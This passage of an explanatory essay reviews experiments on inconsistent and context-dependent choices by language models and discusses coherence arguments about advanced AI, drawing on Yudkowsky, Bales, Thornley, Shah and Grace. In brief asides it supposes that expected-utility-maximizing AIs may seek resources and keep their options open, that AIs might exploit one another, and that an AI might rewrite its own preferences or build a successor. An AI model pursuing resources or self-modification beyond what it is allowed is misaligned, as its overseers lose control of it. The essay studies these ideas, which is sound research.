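N is 1 if a single ranking produces every answer. For human answers to the car dilemmas, the estimated weights are 59%, 26% and 15%, which gives N = 2.57. People's most common ranking protects children and pregnant women, and the second most common protects doctors and executives. The table shows the estimates for the language models, with an asterisk where the fitting procedure did not converge well.

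| Model | Car dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

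The highest estimates are unreliable because the analysis allowed at most five rankings and was less accurate in simulations with five. In eight of the 28 cases the estimate is 1.00, but the test still rejected a single ranking with equal noise. Something other than multiple rankings must explain those violations, possibly unequal noise.

A model can also have several rankings without having several sets of values. OLMo 3 7B has nearly five rankings of cities by population, even though that question has a right answer. DeepSeek-R1 14B places Denver third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one, as if it had conflicting beliefs about the city's size. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion and distinguish it from the rankings in moral dilemmas, which they think may reflect different values in the training data.

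The mixture usually predicted choices between pairs left out of the fitting at least as well as a single ranking did, which is the best evidence for it. The gains were largest for the car dilemmas and half-lives. But the analysis cannot distinguish several rankings from errors correlated across items, and nobody has yet checked the rankings against the language models' reasoning or internal activity.

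The idea has a precedent in economics. Gil Kalai, Ariel Rubinstein and Ran Spiegler proposed in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (2002) that a person may use different rankings for different menus. The diner who orders chicken from a short menu and steak when frog's legs are available uses two rankings. If any number of rankings is allowed, the theory can explain any choices, because each option can have its own ranking that puts it first. Kalai and colleagues proved that one fewer ranking than there are options is always enough, and that with many options almost all possible patterns of choice need that many. The theory is therefore informative only when a few rankings explain many choices.

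In that theory the ranking depends on the menu, whereas in Chawla and colleagues' model it is drawn at random, with the same probabilities for every pair. This makes their model easier to refute. Suppose a language model made each choice in the usual cycle among the likely bet, the long shot and the sure sum 80% of the time. The three frequencies would add up to 2.4, above the limit of 2 for randomly drawn rankings. Under the older theory, two rankings would be enough to explain the cycle, with the second used for only one of the pairs. If researchers could find what in the prompt determines the ranking, they could describe the mixture as a regular dependence on context instead.

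### Choosing by category

Bordalo, Gennaioli, Lanzani and Shleifer proposed one account of how context might affect choice in *A cognitive theory of reasoning and choice* (2026). In their earlier salience model, the menu determines how much attention each attribute gets. In the new theory, a person first decides what kind of problem she faces by comparing it with problems she remembers, and that category then directs her attention.

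Suppose a fancy jar of jam costs $3 more than a standard one, and its extra quality is worth $2.50 to a shopper. If she weighs price and quality equally, she buys the standard jar. In a farm shop she may see the purchase as a treat, and so give quality a weight of 1.2 and price a weight of 0.8. The extra quality then counts as $3.00 and the extra cost as $2.40, so she buys the fancy jar. The more often she has bought things for pleasure, the more readily she sees a purchase as a treat.

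*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) tested whether language models behave this way, using about 140,000 choices between standard and premium products. Before each choice, the prompt gave a cue suggesting either pleasure, such as a small reward to oneself, or practicality, such as an ordinary purchase. Seven of the 12 models were open models with at most 32 billion parameters, three from Gemma 3 and four from Qwen 3. The other five were Qwen 3.7 Plus, DeepSeek v4 Pro, GLM 5.2, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT 5.4. These models are more recent than those in most of the other studies, but GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash are still a generation behind GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4.

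Every model chose the premium product more often with a pleasure cue than with a practical one, and the average model chose it more than twice as often. Describing the purchase as a treat had the largest effect, and paying with a gift card instead of from a bank account had the smallest.

The theory also predicts that a pleasure cue makes people less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality. Sun and colleagues tested this on the ten models whose output probabilities they could observe, by making small changes to prices and product descriptions. Both predictions held in 26% of the combinations of model and cue, about as often as if the direction of each change in sensitivity were random. The models generally responded sensibly to price and quality, so their choices were not purely noise.

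The evidence for categorization itself is stronger. When Sun and colleagues put eight example problems before a choice that had no cue of its own, the share of premium choices rose from 49% with no examples about pleasure to 74% when all eight were about pleasure. Cues also had a larger effect on ambiguous products than on those that were clearly practical, like dish soap, or clearly for pleasure, like watercolour paints.

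These context effects are not necessarily mistakes. A shopper who describes a purchase as a treat has said something about what she wants, so an assistant might reasonably recommend the better product. Sun and colleagues mention this sort of inference as a possible reason the most advanced models in their sample were the most sensitive to context.

Size did not reliably reduce the effect. The two largest Qwen 3 models were less sensitive than the two smallest, but the largest Gemma 3 model was about three times as sensitive as the smallest. Letting the Qwen models reason before answering did not reduce the effect either, and significantly increased it in two of them. These results are compatible with Mazeika and colleagues' finding that coherence grows with scale, because a model can rank options consistently within one context and still rank them differently in another.

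### Adding another option

Buchanan and Foster also tested menu independence by adding a third portfolio that was worse than both others. They scored each model by how much the odds between the original two changed. A score of 1 means the odds stayed the same, and 0.5 means they changed by a factor of three. Scores ranged from 0.12 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B.

These scores make Gemma look much less consistent than it is. Its odds respond almost forty times as strongly as Llama's to each point of expected return, so even a small change in how it values a portfolio changes the odds a lot. Measured in expected return, the typical shift was about 2 points for Gemma and 4 for Llama. The scores also don't include the direction of the change, so they cannot show whether the third portfolio had the effect that focusing or relative thinking would predict.

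In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) ran a larger, preregistered test with almost 300,000 calls to Jev, a commercial model that assigns a probability to each option on a list instead of writing text. Jev is a specialized classifier, so it is hard to judge how far it is from the leading general models. The options were also labels with right answers, such as the type of request in a message to a bank, so the results concern judgement more than preference.

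Every kind of added option changed the odds between the right answer and its strongest rival. Adding an unrelated news topic typically changed them by 22% to 26%, even though the topic received at most 0.1% of the probability. Run-to-run noise alone produced changes of 16% to 19%. The effect grew as the list got longer, and with 255 options the odds typically changed by a factor of more than two.

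Some of these changes were systematic. Adding an option similar to the wrong answer made the wrong answer less likely, the opposite of the usual decoy effect. Adding a paraphrase of the wrong answer also reduced mostly the original wrong answer's probability, while the right answer's fell only from 66% to 64%. If the odds between the first two options had stayed fixed, as menu independence requires here, the right answer would have fallen to about 49%. Jev's behaviour seems more sensible than that, because repeating a wrong answer in other words should not make it more likely.

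Rajput and colleagues removed almost all of the context dependence by asking the model a separate yes-or-no question about each option. But the model then picked the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often, so showing it the options together also helped it choose correctly.

Position effects are inconsistent across studies. Most of Buchanan and Foster's open models favoured the first option, but *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) found the opposite when six models chose among three products. Being listed first lowered a product's chance of selection by 16 to 37 percentage points, although the effect was not significant for Claude Sonnet 4. The other models were GPT-5, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, all well behind the leaders of late 2026.

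### Changing the question

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, found a much larger effect of wording across 82 models from 11 families, including Claude, GPT, Gemini, Llama and Qwen. In their problem, everyone in the world votes for A or B. Those who choose A always survive, while those who choose B die unless enough others choose B. When the prompt began by stating that choosing A guarantees survival, models chose B 4.3% of the time. When it described what happens if a majority chooses each option, they chose B 68.8% of the time. Mistral's models switched completely, while the share of DeepSeek's models' choices that were B rose only from 25% to 35%.

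The two versions have the same consequences, except that the second doesn't say what happens in an exact tie. But the best choice depends on what other voters will do. If a model predicts that they will read the same prompt, wording that makes cooperation more prominent could be a good reason to choose B. The experiment therefore shows that choices are very sensitive to wording, but not necessarily that preferences are inconsistent.

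Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, compared models' general principles with their choices in particular cases, using GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all now several generations old. They found frequent mismatches, but some of the paired questions are about different things. In one pair, the first question is whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner, and the second has the model play a character and choose a partner. Choosing the richer partner in that role is consistent with the view that most people care more about looks.

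Like M. K., who valued a bet differently when it was presented alone, language models rate outcomes differently when they see them together. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports a stock-trading task in which models, including Kimi K2.5, rated gains and losses. When each outcome appeared in its own prompt, the ratings rose less and less as the amounts grew. The ratings became almost exactly proportional to the amounts when all the outcomes appeared in one prompt. In most conditions, the models also chose the option with the higher average payoff at least 99% of the time.

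### Whether reasoning makes choices more consistent

In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about reasoning than Sun and colleagues did. They gave 20 models choices between gambles and found that the models fell into two groups. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 usually chose the gamble with the higher average payoff, regardless of the order of the options or whether the prompt described gains or losses. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were much more sensitive to both. Comparisons between versions of the same open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning causes the difference. All of these models are at least a generation behind the leading ones, and the study used only three basic pairs of gambles.

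The type of problem may explain the disagreement. When a problem states the odds and payoffs, a model can calculate each option's average payoff and choose on that basis. It can't calculate what better jam is worth, so reasoning may just give it more opportunity to act on the cue.

Asking a model to reason is also different from training it to reason. When Buchanan and Foster asked four small open models to reason before choosing a portfolio, position bias became stronger in all four and switched direction in one. When Llama 3.1 8B reasoned first, the favoured position affected its choices as much as about 14 percentage points of extra expected return.

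### The missing test of regret and salience theory

None of these experiments tests whether language models compare outcomes state by state. Ge and colleagues come closest, because one of the formulas they fitted to the models' choices was a version of regret theory. But they described the gambles by their odds or by lists of past payoffs, and did not vary which outcomes of the two gambles occurred in the same state. Even a good fit could therefore reflect an unusual attitude to risk instead of regret. No published study appears to have varied this pairing of outcomes for a language model.

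A researcher could easily run such a test by asking a language model to choose between the long shot and the likely bet on the same hundred tickets, then asking again with the long shot's £18 moved from tickets 1–30 to tickets 71–100. The regret-averse chooser and the local thinker would both switch from the likely bet to the long shot. A language model that calculates average payoffs would choose the long shot both times.

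Gambles like X and Y, which offer the same prizes with the same odds, would allow a more sensitive test. A model that calculates averages would rate them equally, and the order of the options affects choices most when they are tied. The researcher would therefore have to show the gambles in both orders, and could add £1 to each of Y's payoffs to see whether the model still chose X. The table would need the same number of columns each time, to avoid the event-splitting that distorted the results of earlier experiments on people. New payoffs would be better than published ones, since a model's training data may include the original gambles and the usual answers.

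## What coherence arguments about AI imply for these agents

Some writers on AI predict that advanced systems will not have cyclic preferences. They rely on coherence arguments, which hold that an agent must act as an expected utility maximizer or accept avoidable losses. Steve Omohundro made this argument in 2007 and 2008, and Eliezer Yudkowsky developed it. Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) gives the example of someone with cyclic preferences among pizza toppings who pays a penny and ends up with the slice he started with.

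Yudkowsky also applies the argument to rates of exchange. Alice has eight apples and an orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, and then another orange for three apples. She ends up with five apples and an orange, so she has lost three apples for nothing. Yudkowsky argues that an agent must trade at consistent rates to avoid such losses. An observer can then describe those rates with utilities, even if the agent never thinks in numbers.

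Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, divides the argument into three premises:

1. Exploitability: if an agent violates any of the four axioms behind expected utility, someone could offer it a series of trades that leads to a certain loss.
2. Avoidance: advanced AI will not be exploitable in this way.
3. Informativeness: knowing that an AI acts as if it maximized expected utility helps people predict what it will do.

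The exploitability and avoidance premises together imply that advanced AI will act like an expected utility maximizer, whatever goes on inside it. The informativeness premise makes that conclusion useful. Bales thinks all three premises fail as stated, but that weaker versions may hold.

### Which axioms the argument supports

Bales argues that the exploitability premise fails for continuity. Suppose an agent prefers £8 for certain to any gamble between £18 and its own destruction, however unlikely destruction is. It would pay a penny to remove a one-in-ten risk of destruction from an otherwise certain £18, and would pay the same to remove a one-in-a-billion risk. This may look foolish, but it isn't a certain loss, because the agent gets some safety for its penny. Nobody has found a true money pump for continuity. Bales adds that an advanced AI might well behave like this, for example if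 it gave infinite weight to the suffering of infinitely many people.

This gap does not help the regret-averse chooser or the local thinker under the smooth rule. Both satisfy continuity, because their margins change gradually with the probabilities, so a small enough risk never overturns a strict preference. They violate transitivity and, when gambles have separate draws, independence. Bales accepts that there are money-pump arguments for both axioms.

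The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects to a different part of the argument. He argued in 2023 that there are no coherence theorems, meaning nobody has proved that an agent must either maximize expected utility or make choices that leave it worse off than necessary. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem shows that an agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms can be described as maximizing expected utility, but it doesn't show that violating the axioms leads to losses. Money-pump arguments do concern losses, but they depend on assumptions about how the agent will behave.

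Thornley's main example is an agent with incomplete preferences. It has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and it still has none when a dollar is added to the egg. (An indifferent agent would then prefer the egg and the dollar.) A trader might get the agent to swap the egg and the dollar for the album, and then the album for the egg alone. Neither swap goes against its preferences, but it has lost a dollar.

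The agent can protect itself by never taking anything it likes less than something it has already turned down. After it gives up the egg with the dollar, it refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. Refusing doesn't go against its preferences, because it never preferred the egg to the album. Thornley shows that this policy never makes an agent act against its preferences if the agent knows what offers are coming, looks ahead, and has transitive strict preferences.

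Critics reply that each refusal commits the agent to one more comparison, so it gradually comes to behave as if its preferences were complete. Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds when the aim is to predict behaviour. Training may also affect whether an agent's preferences are complete. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that developers usually collect human preferences by making people choose between two alternatives, without letting them answer that the two are incomparable, and describes this as a basic flaw in current alignment methods.

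The regret-averse chooser cannot simply adopt Thornley's policy. Her preferences are complete, since the regret rule gives a margin for every pair of options, but they are not transitive. Suppose she adopts the policy anyway, owns the likely bet, and meets a trader who charges a penny for each swap.

| Offer | What she has already turned down | What she prefers | What the policy permits |
|---|---|---|---|
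| Swap the likely bet for the sure sum | Nothing | Accept | Either answer |
| Swap the sure sum for the long shot | Likely bet | Accept | Only refusing |
| Swap the sure sum for the likely bet | Likely bet, long shot | Refuse | Neither answer |

At the second offer, the policy makes her refuse the long shot because she likes it less than the likely bet she gave up, even though she prefers it to the sure sum by 1.32. At the third offer, the policy rules out keeping the sure sum, because she likes it less than the long shot she just refused. It also rules out taking the likely bet, because that now comes with a 2p loss she could have avoided by keeping the bet in the first place.

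Replacing one of her three preferences with a gap would not be enough. If she still prefers the sure sum to the likely bet and the likely bet to the long shot, Thornley's guarantee requires her to prefer the sure sum to the long shot, the reverse of her original preference. To keep the cycle, she needs one of the other defences, such as comparing everything on the original menu or sticking to a plan.

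*Savage Without Monotonicity* and a related 2026 forum post, *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima*, argue that even expected utility maximization allows some wasteful choices. Both concern Savage's theory, which allows an event with positive probability to consist of infinitely many pieces that each have probability zero. Suppose an option improves by 1 unit of utility on the first piece, 1/2 on the second, 1/3 on the third, and so on. The improvement exceeds 1/100 on only 99 pieces, which together still have probability zero, so the expected gain is at most 1/100. The same argument works for any smaller positive number, so the expected gain is zero. An expected utility maximizer is therefore indifferent between the original option and one that is better throughout the event.

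This is a problem for anyone who claims that satisfying the axioms guarantees that an agent avoids waste, but it cannot arise with a finite number of states. It does not support cyclic preferences among three ordinary gambles.

### Coarse outcomes or fine ones

Whether the coherence argument applies to a regret-averse chooser depends on what counts as an outcome. If only money counts, her preferences form a cycle and the argument applies. If the forgone payoff counts too, she already maximizes expected utility, so the argument gives her no reason to change. But then an observer can't infer from the fact that she maximizes expected utility whether she will pay for a series of trades that ends with the option she started with.

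Bales makes the same point about an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. The agent may most want a banana at the first step, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third. If its utilities depend on time in this way, it gets what it wants at each step.

In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), the AI researcher Rohin Shah takes this to its limit. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a the agent's next action. Define

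U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would in fact do a after h, and 0 otherwise.

Whatever the agent does, it scores the maximum at every step. A robot that only twitches maximizes this kind of utility, and so does an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with the letter A. Neither has what we would ordinarily call a goal, and it's hard to see how anyone could exploit them. Shah concludes that we cannot infer that an AI has goals just because it is intelligent and coherent. He accepts that people may build AI systems with goals, but that is a claim about people and does not follow from the theorems.

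The usual reply is that nobody would want a robot that goes round in circles. Developers train AI systems to bring about results, such as a working program or a profitable trade, and training that rewards results will penalize circling. On this view, Yudkowsky's examples were always about states of the world, such as who has which fruit or how many patients survive. The apple trader ends up with the same apple and 3p less, so a utility function that depends only on such states cannot justify the trades.

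The argument now depends on what developers will reward and what goals their systems will learn, and no theorem settles either. Some useful goals also concern more than final states. A company may want a trading program that makes money and never breaks the law, so the program's goals must cover how it makes the money. People also value what happens along the way. As Katja Grace of the research organisation AI Impacts points out, an airline that sells someone a round trip hasn't money-pumped her, although she ends up where she started with less money.

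*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a 2019 reply to Shah, suggests asking whether it is useful to model something as an expected utility maximizer, rather than whether a utility function exists for it. Any object maximizes a function that gives 1 to whatever it actually causes, but describing a rock that way isn't useful. The reply argues that when the model is useful, the object's behaviour will look goal-directed, at least to the person using the model.

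Regret theory does well on this test, even when outcomes are described in fine detail. Shah's function needs a separate entry for everything the robot does, whereas the regret-averse chooser's utilities all follow from C, Q and the division between regret and rejoicing. An observer who knows these can predict her choices between gambles she has never seen. An observer who knew only that she maximized some utility function could not make any of these predictions.

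If outcomes include regret, a new offer can leave an agent worse off, as the long shot did when the chooser already held the sure sum. An AI like this might pay to have fewer offers, whereas a common worry about expected utility maximizers is that they will keep their options open and seek resources, because both help with almost any goal. The AI would still have reason to want more money.

The local thinker has no such defence. Under Broome's restriction her outcomes remain coarse, and the coherence argument applies to her in full.

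Coherence arguments are therefore informative only if we have some independent knowledge of what an AI values. Bales suggests seeking this knowledge by studying systems trained with current methods, or by arguing that an AI's utility function is likely to be simple. *Math for AI safety* (2026) says that being able to predict an agent's effective utility function from its training would be "an important advance in AI safety".

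### Who would exploit them

Bales's main objection to the avoidance premise is that an AI loses nothing by being exploitable only in theory. To exploit it in practice, someone has to know its preferences, want to take advantage of them, and have the goods to trade. Making an AI satisfy the axioms would not stop people from taking advantage of it in other ways, such as by lying to it, threatening it or knowing more about the market. Teaching it finance might be more useful than working to make it consistent.

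Bales also notes that exploitable institutions survive. Company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences, and competition has not forced them to abandon it. Governments change their preferences when a new party wins an election. Bales calls these considerations "far from decisive", and they are weak evidence about machines, since a board has reasons to vote that a single AI system lacks.

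The regret-averse chooser fits his argument well, because a trader can money-pump her only under special conditions and for a few pounds at most. A developer who knew this might reasonably leave her preferences as they are.

The case is much weaker for agents that respond to decoys. A shop already controls its menu, and it can put a $30 wine next to a $20 one without knowing a particular customer's preferences. Current language models give sellers similar opportunities, because they sometimes change their choices when a product moves up a list or the prompt calls a purchase a treat. Adding a decoy does not by itself guarantee a loss, so it isn't exploitation in Bales's sense. But it can cost the customer money, so the developer of a shopping agent would have good reason to prevent it.

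Exploiters may also become more capable. Bales leaves open whether AI systems would exploit one another more easily than people do, for example by getting access to each other's source code. If they would, money pumps that no human trader would bother with might become worth running.

### What training and self-modification would remove

Even strong pressure against exploitation would probably not remove every inconsistency. Working out the best action from all possible histories takes far too much computation, as both Bales and *Math for AI safety* note, so real systems will have to take shortcuts. Yudkowsky accepts that perfect coherence usually takes too many resources, but replies that humans may be unable to see a powerful AI's remaining mistakes, in which case it will still look coherent to them. Bales similarly suggests weakening the claim, so that an AI acts like an expected utility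 maximizer mainly in situations that it often meets or in which people are likely to exploit it.

Small inconsistencies may also cost an agent too little to matter. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) calculates the possible loss for inconsistent predictions rather than preferences. Let D measure, from 0 to 1, how far a model's current prediction is from the average prediction it expects to make after learning more. Under the paper's betting rules, a bettor can be certain of taking at most a fraction D/(1 + D) of the model's wealth. That is a third when D is 0.5, but less than 1% when D is 0.01. If preferences behave similarly, agents have less incentive to remove smaller inconsistencies.

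Training may also remove only the kinds of inconsistency it targets. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026), which is also about beliefs, considers training a language model against sets of bets of limited complexity. It predicts that the model would become consistent on new cases up to that level of complexity, but not one level above it. By analogy, an AI trained to avoid preference cycles among three options might still have cycles among four.

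Training could even make a model's preferences depend more on context. A model trained on people's choices will score better if it reproduces their responses to decoys and wording, unless its developers correct for those responses.

An AI might also remove its own inconsistencies or design a successor without them, but Bales argues that it may not want to. Suppose an AI whose preferences form the usual cycle builds a successor that ranks the likely bet first, the long shot second and the sure sum last. The successor would pay to exchange the sure sum for the likely bet, which the original AI considers a change for the worse. Any transitive successor must lack at least one of the original's three preferences, so each has some drawback of this kind from the original's point of view.

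Bales assumes here that the AI cares about results regardless of who chooses them. Regret may not fit that assumption, because an agent feels it about its own choices. An agent that feels regret but never rejoices gets less from the likely bet than one that feels nothing about the long shot it gave up, so it has a reason to build a successor without regret. An agent that rejoices as strongly as it regrets gets slightly more than the one that feels nothing, so it has a reason to give its successor both feelings.

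A local thinker has a clearer motive to change, since its uneven attention loses it money and brings no benefit. But it may not recognize the correction as an improvement. In a single choice between the likely bet and the long shot, correcting its attention would mean taking the long shot, which it likes less. It would accept the correction for a hundred such choices with separate draws. The long shots would then pay an average total of £540 and the likely bets £480, and the contrasts between the totals would be too mild to distort its judgement much.

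AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), which Grace mainly wrote, describes coherence as a pressure on AI systems and not a guarantee. Without outside intervention, something like four conditions must hold before the pressure changes an agent:

1. The agent can detect the inconsistency.
2. The realistic chance of loss is large enough to make the problem a priority.
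3. The possibility of loss motivates the agent to become coherent.
4. The agent is able to change its own preferences.

The local thinker fails the first condition if it looks at one choice at a time. The regret-averse chooser may fail the third. She knows that she has lost 3p, but also that she preferred each swap at the time, and her pairwise preferences don't determine which fact should count for more. Grace thinks the pressure is real but may often be too weak to matter.

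Grace also expects agents that become more coherent to stay much as they were, but with less internal conflict. An agent that was indifferent to buying a red ball at any price from ten to fifteen blue balls might settle on exactly twelve, but it is unlikely to start twitching for its own sake. A more coherent agent also wastes less effort working against itself, so she expects greater coherence to make AI systems more goal-directed on average.

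For these agents, though, "much as they were" can mean different things. If the local thinker learns to pay equal attention to every ticket, it will rank the long shot first, the likely bet second and the sure sum last. If the regret-averse chooser stops feeling regret but keeps the same choiceless utilities, she will rank them in the opposite order. Both had made the same pairwise choices among the three options, so an observer who had seen only those choices could have predicted that the cycle would end, but not which ranking would replace it.
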